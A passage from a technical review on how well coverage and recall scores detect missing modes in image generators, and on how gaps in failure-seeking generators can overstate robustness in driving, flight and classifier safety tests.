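Some of the checks are debatable. Salvy and colleagues reran them with their new score, which failed one check with 0.947 against a limit of 0.95, and another with 0.941. They also object to an experiment in which the generator invents new clusters while its total number of points stays the same. The real clusters then get fewer points each, so a score that takes account of proportions ought to fall, but the check counts a fall as a failure. The rerun also changed seven verdicts on the older scores, because the benchmark draws different random numbers in each session. Nearest-neighbour recall, for example, passed 7 checks instead of 9. Even allowing for these problems, the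 scores do poorly. The new one passed 14 of 30 checks, and would still fail 12 if every disputed verdict were counted as a pass.

### Clipped Coverage

The new score, Clipped Coverage, keeps the balls around the real images but counts how many generated images each one contains. By construction, a real image's ball reaches exactly k real neighbours, so a generator with the right proportions should put about k images there too. Each real image scores

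(number of generated images in its ball) / k, up to a maximum of 1,

and the uncalibrated score is the average. The maximum stops a crowd of generated images in one place from making up for a lack of them elsewhere. In the example with a single snowy point at 11, taking k = 2 gives each bare street a full mark and each snowy one half a mark, so the average is 0.75 where Coverage was 1.0.

This average is hard to interpret because, with k = 5, even a perfect generator gets only about 0.75, since by chance many balls contain fewer than five generated images. Salvy and colleagues therefore worked out what a perfect generator would score on average if a share x of its images were replaced by worthless ones. To calibrate a generator's score, they find the x at which this expected average equals the generator's raw average. If x is 0.2, the calibrated score is 0.8. This means that the generator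 covers the data as well as such a mixture would, not that 20% of its images are bad.

The calibration test used a set of real CIFAR-10 photographs with noise images mixed in. Clipped Coverage was the only coverage score that fell in a straight line as the share of noise grew.

Their rare-mode test is closer to our problem. They took 20,000 photographs from eight CIFAR-10 classes as the real set and another 20,000 from the same classes as the generated set, then added up to 2,500 photographs of trucks to the real set only. Clipped Coverage fell as the number of trucks grew. Their matching precision score correctly stayed level, since every generated image still looked real.

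The paper reports that the score fell when trucks made up only 0.00125% of the real set. That figure can't be right, because 0.00125% of 20,000 photographs is a quarter of a photograph. The other percentages for this test are also about 100 times too small for the numbers of images, so the true figure is probably 0.125%, or about 25 trucks. That is still a rare mode, but the fall was easy to spot because only the trucks changed from one step to the next. A tester with a new generator gets a single score and has none from before the trucks went missing to compare it with.

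### Using each image only once

*CADMA* (2026) deals with thinned modes by matching. It starts from the same balls around real images, with one change: no ball may be larger than the average ball, which keeps isolated real images from reaching too far. A real image and a generated image may form a pair if the generated one lies in the real one's ball. Each image may belong to only one pair. A standard algorithm then finds the largest possible number of pairs, and with equal numbers of real and generated images,

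capacity-aware coverage = number of pairs / number of real images.

Two further scores come out of the same matching:

- The mode-dropping score is Coverage (with the smaller balls) minus capacity-aware coverage. It is the share of real images that have a generated image nearby but no partner of their own.
- The mode-collapse score counts the generated images that lie in some real image's ball but have no partner, and divides by the number of real images.

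With the earlier generated points 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 11, all three bare streets have a match. The three snowy streets can match only the point at 11, so one is paired with it and two are left unmatched. That makes four pairs and a capacity-aware coverage of 0.67, while Coverage is 1.0. The mode-dropping score is 0.33. Two of the points near the bare streets are left over, so the mode-collapse score is also 0.33.

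The mode-dropping score has a misleading name, because we have used "mode dropping" for modes that a generator never or almost never produces, and the score leaves out those it never produces. If the generator moves its last snowy point from 11 to 1.2, it has dropped snow altogether, but Coverage and capacity-aware coverage are then both 0.5 and the mode-dropping score is zero. *CADMA* says in a footnote that fully uncovered images lower capacity-aware coverage instead of counting towards this score. A high mode-dropping score therefore suggests that some regions are rare, while low Coverage suggests that some are absent. A tester who looked only at the mode-dropping score could mistake a generator that misses whole modes for a good one.

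In the main test, the generated points started in seven clusters and moved step by step out of six of them into the seventh, so an ideal score would fall in a straight line from 1 to 1/7. Capacity-aware coverage stayed close to that line, while several older scores were still high when the six clusters were nearly empty. The mode-dropping score rose at first, then fell at the last step, when the six clusters went from sparse to empty.

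A second test did the same with CIFAR-10 photographs, thinning nine of the ten classes. In two more tests, outliers replaced the missing images, so nothing piled up in the remaining modes. The table gives the average distance between each score and the ideal line, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Score | Clusters, thinned | Clusters, outliers | CIFAR-10, thinned | CIFAR-10, outliers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
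| Integrated β-recall | 0.230 | 0.260 | 0.368 | 0.560 | 0.355 |
| Nearest-neighbour recall | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.252 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Coverage | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.239 | 0.189 | 0.209 |
| Symmetric recall | 0.180 | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.175 | 0.191 |
| Probabilistic recall | 0.255 | 0.283 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.174 |
| TopR | 0.119 | 0.127 | 0.054 | 0.240 | 0.135 |
| Recall Cover | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.108 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
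| Clipped Coverage | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| Capacity-aware coverage | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.027 |

(TopR is the score that Kim and colleagues proposed. It estimates how densely the images lie at each point and leaves out places where the density is too low to tell from noise.)

The gap between the last two rows and the rest is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between those two is small, and Clipped Coverage was slightly better in one of the four tests. The ranking may also depend on who chose the tests. TopR tracked the ideal line best in the paper that introduced it, and β-recall fell with thinning, as intended, in the paper that introduced it, but here they rank fourth and last, respectively. Nobody seems to have run capacity-aware coverage through the 30 sanity checks yet.

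Matching, unlike an average score, also lets the tester see which real images were left uncovered and use them to decide where to look next. For one GAN trained on CIFAR-10, these images included old-style aircraft and roosters.

### What an average can't detect

Suppose a score works perfectly. It is still an average over real images, so it has the same weakness as an average error rate: losing a region that holds a share p of the data can change it by at most p. A region that holds 0.1% of the data therefore moves the score by at most 0.001, even if the tested model fails on every input in it. (Calibration can stretch this a little. With k = 5, Clipped Coverage magnifies small changes up to about 2.7 times near a perfect score, so the limit there is closer to 0.003.)

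Such a change is smaller than the noise. Salvy and colleagues computed Clipped Coverage on ten subsets of ImageNet, each with 50,000 real images and 50,000 test images, and found a standard deviation as high as 0.0082. They also found that the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. To reduce it to 0.001, a tester would need about 3.4 million real images and as many test images.

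Better coverage of common images can also hide the loss of unusual ones. Strong guidance makes a diffusion model's images more typical, so more of them fall inside the balls around ordinary real images. When *CADMA* compared guidance strengths of 1.5 and 4 on one ImageNet model, capacity-aware coverage rose from 0.786 to 0.826, though the mode-collapse score more than tripled. Mild truncation of a GAN also raised Clipped Coverage, because common kinds of image that the GAN had barely covered became fully covered. A tester who picks the settings with the highest coverage score may therefore get a generator that draws fewer unusual scenes.

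When a generator omits very rare images, Coverage may not fall even by their small share. Suppose 10,000 real photographs include a single snowy street, whose five nearest real neighbours are all bare streets. Its ball must then be large enough to include those neighbours. If the generator makes bare streets in the right proportions but no snowy ones, there is a 31/32 chance that at least one of its images falls inside the ball, and the snowy photograph counts as covered. With five snowy photographs, each still has about a one in two chance of being counted as covered. Salvy and colleagues found an extreme case in CIFAR-10 with a generator so poor that 97% of the real photographs had no generated images in their balls. Four odd photographs, including a toy ship on a stand and a cat on something of its own colour, each had more than 10,000. Limiting the size of the balls, as CADMA does, should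 help with this, but it can't raise the ceiling of 0.001.

Finally, every score here depends only on the extracted features, and it can miss even a difference that those features record. In one of the sanity checks, Räisä and colleagues built the data themselves, without an extractor. The real and generated data did not overlap along one dimension and matched along many others. All six recall-type scores failed to respond properly, probably because the many matching dimensions outweighed the one that differed.

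If the extractor doesn't record the difference between two kinds of image, using more images won't help the score detect that one kind is missing. Suppose it gives the same features to street scenes that differ only in the number on a speed-limit sign, and the generator draws 80 signs but never 30 signs. A real photograph of a 30 sign then counts as covered whenever the matching photograph of an 80 sign does. The generator gets the same score as one that draws both signs, even though a search through it will never show the car a 30 sign.

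## Coverage gaps measured in image generators

A recall or Coverage score estimates how much of the data a generator can produce, but an engineer also needs to know what is missing. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) identified what several GANs leave out by counting the objects in the generated images.

### Objects that disappear from a scene

They used a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image with one of 336 kinds of object, on 10,000 generated scenes and 10,000 real ones. If lamps fill fewer pixels in the generated bedrooms than in the real ones, the GAN draws too few lamps or draws them too small. To sum up the differences in one number, they computed

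‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^½).

Here μ lists the average number of pixels for each kind of object, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how those pixel counts vary together. The subscripts stand for generated and real, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is zero if the averages and covariances match.

On bedrooms, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms gave 5.57, so all three GANs differed from the real data by more than sampling noise. WGAN-GP generated too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN got those about right but still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. A Progressive GAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars and fences.

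Rarity alone doesn't explain these gaps. The GAN neglected people but not fountains, even though people were more common in the real church photographs.

If a GAN draws a person as a smear, the segmentation network may not recognise it, and the pixel count will then be the same as if the GAN had drawn nobody. Bau and colleagues therefore took real photographs that contained the neglected objects and looked for the closest picture the GAN could make to each one. Progressive GAN has 15 layers, and searching directly for the latent code by gradient descent couldn't accurately recover even images that the GAN itself had produced.

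They avoided this problem by splitting the generator into its early and later layers and searching over the numbers that pass between them. The later layers produce every image the GAN can make, so if they can't produce a given photograph, the whole GAN can't either. On the GAN's own images, this search was more than 99% accurate.

When the GAN reconstructed real photographs, it left some objects out entirely instead of blurring or distorting them. It redrew the scene as if the person had never been there. This is about the worst way to fail for robustness testing. An assessor could tell from a malformed pedestrian that the generator has trouble with pedestrians, but would see nothing wrong with a clean picture of an empty pavement.

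Large human figures are probably absent from these GANs, and people in general are rare, but I wouldn't claim more than that. The GANs did draw some people, just too few. The argument about layers is sound, but it relies on the search finding the best match. The 99% figure comes from images the GAN had made, and the search might do worse on real photographs, especially since a penalty kept it near its starting guess. Missing data isn't the cause, because the training photographs contained both large figures and people in general.

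### Counting near-duplicates

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, asked how many different images a GAN produces at all. Their test uses the birthday paradox: in a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 days to choose from. If a GAN picks from N equally likely images, a batch of M images contains a repeat with probability of about

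1 − e^(−M²/2N).

Setting this to 50% gives N = M²/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 × M².

A GAN's output varies continuously, so exact repeats hardly ever happen. Arora and Zhang had a program pick the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, then checked by eye whether any pair was essentially the same picture.

Arora and Zhang tried this on DCGAN, an early image GAN, trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, which by the formula implies about 115,000 different faces. Arora and Zhang use a simpler estimate, the square of the batch size, which gives 160,000. Both numbers are smaller than the training set. As a rough check, 115,000 faces should give a duplicate in 83% of batches of 640, and they found one in about 90%. ALI, a GAN that also trains an encoder, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates half the time,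 which implies about 720,000 faces.

The duplicates weren't copies of training photographs, since the closest training faces looked different. The GAN generated new faces, but not very many distinct ones. The number of distinct faces grew roughly in line with the size of the discriminator before levelling off, which is consistent with the theory about small discriminators.

Variety also differed a lot between classes. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, duplicates became likely in batches of 500 aeroplanes but only 50 cars. This suggests the GAN could generate about 180,000 different aeroplanes and 1,800 different cars, while CIFAR-10 has 6,000 photographs of cars.

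These estimates assume that the GAN produces all its images equally often. If a single image came up 10% of the time, a batch of 20 would contain it at least twice with a probability of 61%, however many other images the GAN could produce. So the test measures the variety of the images a GAN commonly produces. It can't identify the missing images or show whether they are absent or only rare, and a gradient search might still reach some of them. The test also didn't work on VAEs, because their faces were too blurry for a person to judge whether two were the same.

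### Three scores, three winners

More recent work compares many generators on the same data. Farnia and colleagues computed recall and Coverage for six ImageNet generators, and *CADMA* reports capacity-aware coverage for the same six:

| Generator | Recall | Coverage | Capacity-aware coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM (diffusion) | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.492 |
| LDM (diffusion on compressed images) | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.757 |
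| RQ-Transformer (builds an image from a sequence of codes) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.410 |
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.571 |
| GigaGAN (GAN) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.549 |
| BigGAN (GAN) | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.461 |

The settings differ between columns, so only the order within each column means much. ADM comes first on recall, StyleGAN-XL on Coverage and LDM on capacity-aware coverage. RQ-Transformer is joint second on recall and last on capacity-aware coverage. (*CADMA* scored three versions of ADM, and the table shows the one without guidance. Farnia and colleagues list only one ADM, which may be a different version, but LDM would still come first in the last column with either of the others.)

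The known weaknesses of the scores may explain why they disagree. Stray images can inflate recall, and RQ-Transformer had the lowest precision (0.453) of the 11 ImageNet generators in *CADMA*. StyleGAN-XL has a generated image near almost every real one but too few in many places, and Coverage doesn't measure this shortage.

For a worst-case search, it helps to separate these thin regions from regions with no generated images at all. *CADMA* gives enough information to do so. In the table below, the first share is capacity-aware coverage, the second is the mode-dropping score, and the third is whatever remains:

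| Data | Generator | Has a partner | Nearby image only | Nothing nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | BigGAN (2019) | 46.1% | 18.0% | 35.9% |
| ImageNet | ADM, no guidance (2021) | 49.2% | 30.8% | 20.0% |
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL (2022) | 57.1% | 22.0% | 20.9% |
| ImageNet | LDM (2022) | 75.7% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| ImageNet | DiT-XL-2 (2023) | 78.6% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| ImageNet | VAR, largest version (2024) | 79.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
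| Faces | StyleGAN2-ADA (2020) | 28.3% | 19.0% | 52.7% |
| Faces | StyleGAN-XL (2022) | 48.1% | 20.4% | 31.5% |
| Faces | LDM (2022) | 60.6% | 14.3% | 25.1% |
| Bedrooms | StyleGAN (2019) | 46.5% | 21.7% | 31.8% |
| Bedrooms | Projected GAN (2021) | 10.9% | 17.9% | 71.2% |
| Bedrooms | ADM with dropout (2021) | 68.7% | 8.5% | 22.8% |
| Bedrooms | Consistency model (2023) | 28.8% | 28.2% | 43.0% |

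(DiT-XL-2 is a diffusion model built on a transformer, and VAR builds an image from coarse to fine.)

The last column overstates the gaps somewhat. *CADMA* limits the size of the balls, so even a perfect generator would probably produce no images near some isolated photographs. The number of images also differs between datasets, so a face model can't be compared with a bedroom model.

Of the GANs in the 2019 study, StyleGAN best matched the objects in real bedrooms. Yet 31.8% of the real photographs have nothing near them in the output of a StyleGAN trained on the same collection. A generator can therefore produce objects such as beds and curtains in about the right amounts and still miss many kinds of bedroom.

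The consistency model matters to testers because, like a distilled model, it makes an image in one or a few steps. Its precision (0.377) was almost the same as that of iDDPM (0.383), an ordinary diffusion model from 2021. But it generated no images near 43.0% of the real bedroom images, compared with 26.9% for iDDPM. The two models differ in more than speed, so this doesn't show that fast sampling caused the whole difference in coverage.

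### When the training data shrink

Farnia and colleagues also computed recall and Coverage for the generators they had trained on less data:

| Generator | Training data | Recall | Coverage | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL, ImageNet | All | 0.74 | 0.96 | 2,203 |
| StyleGAN-XL, ImageNet | Half | 0.59 | 0.94 | 1,432 |
| StyleGAN-XL, ImageNet | A tenth | 0.42 | 0.93 | 255 |
| LDM, faces | All | 0.44 | 0.74 | 295 |
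| LDM, faces | Half | 0.22 | 0.74 | 261 |
| LDM, faces | A quarter | 0.03 | 0.52 | 170 |

Coverage can stay nearly the same when a generator is trained on much less data, even if other measures of diversity fall sharply. When StyleGAN-XL was trained on a tenth of the ImageNet photographs, its Vendi score fell by 88%, but its Coverage fell by only 0.03. On faces, halving the training data halved recall and left Coverage unchanged.

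StyleGAN-XL had the highest Coverage in the first table, at 0.96, but the version trained on a tenth of the data scored 0.93, which would have tied it with LDM for second place.

### Newer generators usually cover more

There is good evidence that the gaps are getting smaller. On ImageNet, the share of real images with no generated image nearby fell from 35.9% for BigGAN in 2019 to 11.0% for VAR in 2024. The share also fell with model size. For the four sizes of VAR, from smallest to largest, it was 15.8%, 12.8%, 11.5% and 11.0%.

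Some of the apparent progress comes from sampling settings. Guidance alone raised ADM's capacity-aware coverage from 0.492 to 0.674, a gain larger than the remaining difference between ADM and DiT-XL-2 (0.786). Newer models also aren't always better, since Projected GAN did far worse on bedrooms than the older StyleGAN.

In the earlier comparison of guidance strengths on DiT-XL-2, the share of real images with no generated image nearby rose from 12.7% to 13.9% even though capacity-aware coverage improved. This is a small change from a single comparison, and smoother sampling from the largest VAR lowered the share from 11.0% to 10.6%. Still, a tester should check this share separately before increasing guidance.

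These percentages are still averages. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so losing a whole class would change them by only about 0.1 points.

### Unusual members of a class

*CADMA* found nothing close to the old-style aircraft and roosters mentioned earlier in 25,000 pictures from a StyleGAN-XL trained on CIFAR-10, so those are either absent or rarer than about one image in 8,000. Bat-like aircraft and ostrich-like birds appeared too seldom, and red cars too often. Ostriches and stealth aircraft were also among the most unusual CIFAR-10 images by Park and Um's measure, so in these cases the generator produced too few of the kinds of images that were already unusual in the data.

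Many unusual images seem to be rare in diffusion models rather than absent, because changing only the sampling can bring some of them back. Singh and colleagues' reversed guidance almost matched the recall of an earlier method that trains two extra networks to find unusual images, and it had a better FID. Farnia and colleagues report that guidance that rewards variety raised DiT-XL-2's recall from 0.11 to 0.16 and its Coverage from 0.64 to 0.74.

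But changes to sampling help only to a limited extent. Singh and colleagues compared 16 models and sampling methods on small ImageNet images, and none had a recall above 0.69. Recall is too unreliable to conclude that 31% of the images are out of reach, but the result gives no reason to think that better sampling has closed the gap.

Some training methods are designed to leave out unusual images. Balaji, Chellappa and Feizi (2020), in *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation*, mixed handwritten digits into CIFAR-10 as contamination. An ordinary GAN learned to generate both the digits and the photographs. Their GAN learned a weight for each training image, gave the digits low weights and generated only photographs.

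This is useful if the unusual images are mistakes. The method limits the average of (w − 1)² to 2ρ, and if a share γ of the data is contaminated, Balaji and colleagues recommend ρ = γ/(2(1 − γ)). That is exactly enough to give a share γ of the images zero weight and spread their weight evenly over the rest. A team that expects 1% of its street photographs to be faulty would set ρ to about 0.005. If 1% of the photographs show snow, the same setting allows training to give all of them zero weight, in which case the generator would not produce snow.

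### Places and groups of people

Whether a text-to-image model leaves out a place or a group of people can depend on the prompt. Suppose a model given the prompt "a busy street" nearly always draws a European one. If it draws a convincing street in Lagos when the prompt names the city, Lagos streets are only rare under the first prompt, and a tester can reach them by changing it. If it draws the same European shopfronts whatever the prompt, Lagos streets are absent, quite possibly because the training data had few photographs of the city. A tester can't distinguish these two cases by counting the Lagos streets drawn under the first prompt.

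Guidance that rewards variety may help when a model generates the images rarely rather than never. Farnia and colleagues discuss a 2024 version that Askari Hemmat and colleagues developed to make generated images more geographically varied.

The source of the photographs also matters. If a face generator is trained only on celebrities, any kind of face that is uncommon among celebrities will be uncommon in its training data, and adding more images from the same collection won't fix that.

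### Rare industrial defects

Factories have the same problem with defects, because they make far more good parts than bad ones. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UniDG*, partly blame a lack of suitable training data for poor results in generating defects. They combined 50 public datasets into a collection of 300,000 examples, some synthetic, covering 269 types of defect. They then trained a model to copy a defect from a reference photograph onto a chosen part of another product.

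They report that it reproduced rare defects more faithfully than Nano Banana Pro, a commercial image generator from Google. The comparison relies on example pictures and doesn't count failures, so it doesn't show that the commercial model can't draw these defects.

The generator's training data also affected results on a separate benchmark of industrial products. They trained classifiers on generated defects and tested how well the classifiers could tell real defect types apart. Accuracy was 65.5% when the generator had only practised restoring a defect to its own photograph, and 74.9% when it had also practised moving defects between photographs and between products. A further round of training for realism and consistency raised accuracy to 77.4% but made the defects slightly less varied.

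None of the benchmark's photographs were in the training data. Fan and colleagues also retrained the model without any of the benchmark's defect categories, and it did only slightly worse. So a generator can sometimes draw a kind of defect missing from its training data if given a reference photograph. This approach doesn't help with defects nobody has photographed yet. The model also still fails when the reference and the product differ too much in scale, lighting or texture.

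## Tests where the true failures are known

To measure how many failures a generator hides, researchers need a list of failures from another source. In simulated driving and flight, enough random simulations can produce one, and researchers have used such lists to show that some search methods found no failures in systems that do fail. The evidence for image classifiers is less direct. Some researchers have built artificial images from a known formula, and others have proved how little of a space a set of samples covers. Those results make it plausible that a learned generator can make a classifier look more robust than it is, but they don't measure by how much.

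### Three weeks of simulated traffic

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated a self-driving car that enters a four-way junction from the south. One other car arrives from any of the four directions. The self-driving car measures the other car's position and speed with a noisy sensor, taking 23 readings per run. Each reading has four errors, so 92 numbers describe all the sensor errors in a run. The tested model is the rule the self-driving car uses to speed up and brake, and a failure is a collision.

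The researchers first ran 770.7 million simulations with random sensor errors, which took three weeks on a computer cluster. They set the noise high enough to produce a workable number of crashes, so the crash rates don't describe real cars.

They then trained two generators to produce sensor errors that cause crashes. In each round, the generator proposes errors, the simulator runs them, and the generator learns from the runs in which the cars came closest together. One was a diffusion model, which also received the cars' starting positions and speeds. The other was the cross-entropy method, which fits a Gaussian to the most dangerous runs. Both learn during the search, unlike an image generator trained on photographs collected beforehand, but they can still miss some kinds of crash.

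| Other car comes from | Random runs | Crashes found | Diffusion model, crash rate | Diffusion model, Coverage | Cross-entropy, crash rate | Cross-entropy, Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707,200,000 | 1,028 | 21.34% | 0.80 | 0% | – |
| North | 2,500,000 | 1,892 | 0.48% | 0.90 | 1.30% | 0.48 |
| West | 50,000,000 | 1,083 | 0.94% | 0.43 | 0.69% | 0.24 |
| East | 11,000,000 | 1,017 | 1.60% | 0.78 | 1.38% | 0.38 |

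The crash rates are for sensor errors that the generators proposed. Coverage is the share of the randomly found crashes that have a generated crash nearby.

### What a tester would have concluded without the random runs

In the south scenario, the car crashes about once in 688,000 random runs. The cross-entropy method ran for about 32 hours and produced no crashes, while more than a fifth of the diffusion model's proposals caused one. A tester with only the cross-entropy result would have overestimated the car's robustness, because the worst outcome in that search was a safe run.

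Wang and colleagues explain that crashes in this scenario are widely spread, with no main cluster, so a single Gaussian can't represent them. The diffusion model succeeded in the same scenario, which supports their explanation over the possibility that the Gaussian method failed just because crashes were rarest there.

In the other three scenarios, both generators found crashes, so a tester using either would have correctly concluded that the car can crash. The generators differed in how many kinds of crash they found. In the west scenario, the cross-entropy method largely missed two groups of crashes that were prominent in the random runs, and 76% of the known crashes had no generated crash nearby. A tester might still have considered the method nearly as good as the diffusion model, because its crash rate was not far below. Engineers who fixed every crash the method found could have left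 many of the common crashes in place.

The diffusion model did better, but it still left 57% of the known crashes in the west scenario without a close match. Wang and colleagues describe its Coverage as high in every scenario, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.43. The model may produce the missing crashes rarely rather than never, since Wang and colleagues compared only about a thousand generated crashes per scenario. In the south scenario, a tester might not mind losing some of the missed crashes, in which the cars moved sideways unusually because of abnormal steering after the collision.

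The list of known crashes has gaps too. A kind of crash that makes up 0.1% of all crashes in the south scenario has a 36% chance of being absent from a random list of 1,028 crashes. We can therefore learn little about the rarest crashes from these Coverage scores.

### More crashes but fewer kinds

In the north scenario, the cross-entropy method's proposals caused crashes 2.7 times as often as the diffusion model's, but its Coverage was 0.48, compared with 0.90 for the diffusion model. A tester who compared the two by crash rate would have picked the method that missed more failures.

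Wang and colleagues say the two scores sometimes trade off. A generator that keeps proposing the few most likely crashes wastes few runs. To find other kinds of crash, it has to propose sensor errors that are less certain to cause one, so its crash rate falls. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since the diffusion model did better on both scores in the other three scenarios.

They attribute the cross-entropy method's low Coverage to mode-seeking, the tendency to settle on a few likely kinds of failure. Their plots for the north scenario suggest a slightly different problem, because the method produced too few crashes at the far left and far right and too many of a rare kind in the middle. This pattern resembles the wide bell curve that maximum likelihood fits to data with two peaks.

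The trade-off is clearer in a follow-up study, which made the diffusion models faster. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, distilled each 1,000-step model into a one-step model, partly by training it against a discriminator. The new models were about 89 times as fast:

| Other car comes from | Crash rate, 1,000 steps | Crash rate, one step | Coverage, 1,000 steps | Coverage, one step |
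|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 21.34% | 26.70% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| North | 0.48% | 2.32% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| West | 0.94% | 1.40% | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| East | 1.60% | 1.64% | 0.78 | 0.58 |

In all four scenarios, the crash rate rose and Coverage fell. In the north scenario, crashes became almost five times as frequent, while the share of known crashes with a close match fell from 90% to 20%. Without the random runs, a tester would have seen only that the new models were faster and found more crashes.

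The same study shows how common failures can crowd out rare ones. Wang and colleagues first tried to train one diffusion model for all four directions. With random sensor errors, crashes with a car from the north are about 520 times as common as crashes with a car from the south. The northern crashes soon dominated the training data, and the model missed the other directions. Training a separate model for each direction avoided this, but only because the researchers knew in advance how to divide up the problem.

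A generator with gaps can still be useful. The one-step models helped a new controller plan around likely crashes. It crashed 11 times in 130,000 runs, compared with 29 for the old one. That comparison used ordinary simulations, so gaps in the generators couldn't hide the new controller's failures.

### A moon lander and a fighter jet

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) had earlier compared similar methods on five other problems. One was a system that stops an F-16 fighter jet from flying into the ground. Another was a simulated moon lander that fails if it touches down outside its landing pad. Collecting 1,000 known failures of the lander took 2 billion random runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

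Besides a diffusion model and the cross-entropy method, this time with two Gaussians, they tried adaptive stress testing. That method uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that disturbs the system in whatever way is most likely to make it fail. The figures are averages over five training runs:

| Method | Lander, failure rate | Lander, Coverage | F-16, failure rate | F-16, Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
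| Diffusion model | 67% | 0.88 | 69% | 0.98 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | – | 42% | 0.34 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.03 | 41% | 0.002 |

The cross-entropy method found no failures of the lander, which is a second direct measurement of overstated robustness. Adaptive stress testing had the highest failure rate on the lander, but only 3% of the known failures had a generated failure nearby. Delecki and colleagues explain that the method learns to produce a single most likely failure. The lander can miss the pad on either side, so a tester who relied on this method might fix a drift to the left without finding the drift to the right.

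Results can also depend on the random seed. On the F-16, the cross-entropy method's failure rate averaged 42% but varied by about 41 percentage points around that average, so two teams using the same method with different seeds could reach very different conclusions about the same aircraft.

### When the result is a probability

Some testers want to know how likely a failure is in normal use, and a generator that seeks out failures obviously produces them too often. Importance sampling corrects for this. If p(x) is the probability of an input in normal use and q(x) is its probability under the generator, then

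estimated failure probability = the average of p(x)/q(x) over the generated inputs, counting safe inputs as zero.

If a system has three equally likely kinds of failure and the generator never produces one of them, the estimated failure probability settles at two thirds of the true value, however many inputs the tester generates.

The error is less predictable if the generator produces the third kind of failure very rarely. Suppose that kind has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in normal use and 1 in a million under the generator. A test with 10,000 inputs will contain none of these failures 99% of the time, and the estimate will be too low. In most of the remaining cases it will contain exactly one, with a weight of 100, which adds 1 percentage point to the estimate instead of the correct 0.01 percentage points. Every test therefore gives a wrong estimate, although the estimates are correct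 on average.

*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) measured this kind of error on a two-dimensional problem with three failure regions, using 100 million random samples to determine the true probability. A sampler that seldom tried extreme values missed the third region, and its estimates were clearly biased. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), two existing samplers also gave biased estimates. The bias tended to grow as failures became rarer or the number of samples fell, which is when testers most need these samplers to be reliable.

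These wrong safety figures were measured on small mathematical problems with simple samplers, but the same difficulty can arise with neural networks. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025), which searches the latent space of a reversible generator, warns that failure estimates become inaccurate if the sampler covers the true distribution poorly. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that, for language models, an estimate can collapse even though the sampler produces failures more often than the original model does. A failure here is a harmful or otherwise unwanted answer to a fixed prompt.

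### Letters drawn by a formula

Random simulation cannot list all realistic photographs, so researchers who need ground truth for images have to make the images themselves. Stutz and colleagues, for example, created letters from 1,000 fonts and searched for misclassified ones in two ways. The first search used the drawing process itself, changing a letter's position, slant, size and rotation. The second used VAE-GANs, one per letter, trained on images from the drawing process. A VAE-GAN is a VAE whose decoder also trains against a discriminator.

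The two searches found different errors. The search using the true process found misclassified letters that were visibly shifted, slanted or rotated. The VAE-GAN made smaller changes, often to the thickness or details of the strokes, and some of its letters were shapes that the true process couldn't have drawn. A tester who had only the VAE-GAN might find many errors involving thick strokes but miss most of those caused by rotation.

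That makes an overstated result plausible, but the study doesn't measure one. Stutz and colleagues plot success rates as curves and don't give error rates that would let a reader compare the two searches. Such rates would also be hard to interpret, because the searches covered different images. Each search could change every number in its code by up to 0.3, but a change of 0.3 in a rotation setting covers different images from a change of 0.3 in a VAE-GAN's code. The search through the true process also kept the font fixed, so neither search covered everything the other did.

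Their training experiments are more informative. They trained classifiers on the errors from each search and measured accuracy on ordinary test images. Errors from the true process improved accuracy considerably, especially with few training images, and errors from the VAE-GAN seemed to preserve that benefit. A VAE-GAN still helped with handwritten characters, for which the true process is unknown. The benefit largely disappeared with pictures of clothing, but returned when they trained on shifted, slanted, resized and rotated images instead.

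So the clothing generator didn't supply variation that simple geometric changes could. Stutz and colleagues say that the errors found with it weren't close enough to the mistakes classifiers make on real images. The generator may have left out some images or drawn others badly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### A search through the true set of images

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) uses no learned generator. Each image shows a single curve, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the version called SineNet, a formula turns 1,200 random numbers into a curve, and a program works out the correct answer from the coordinates. A search can therefore change the numbers without leaving the true set of images, then check whether the correct answer has changed.

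A standard image classifier trained on about 66 million curves, each used only once, classified 98.75% of new curves correctly. The most effective search within the true set reduced its accuracy to 94.8%. A pixel attack whose changes were hard to see reduced accuracy to 12.86%, but nearly all the images it produced lay outside the true set.

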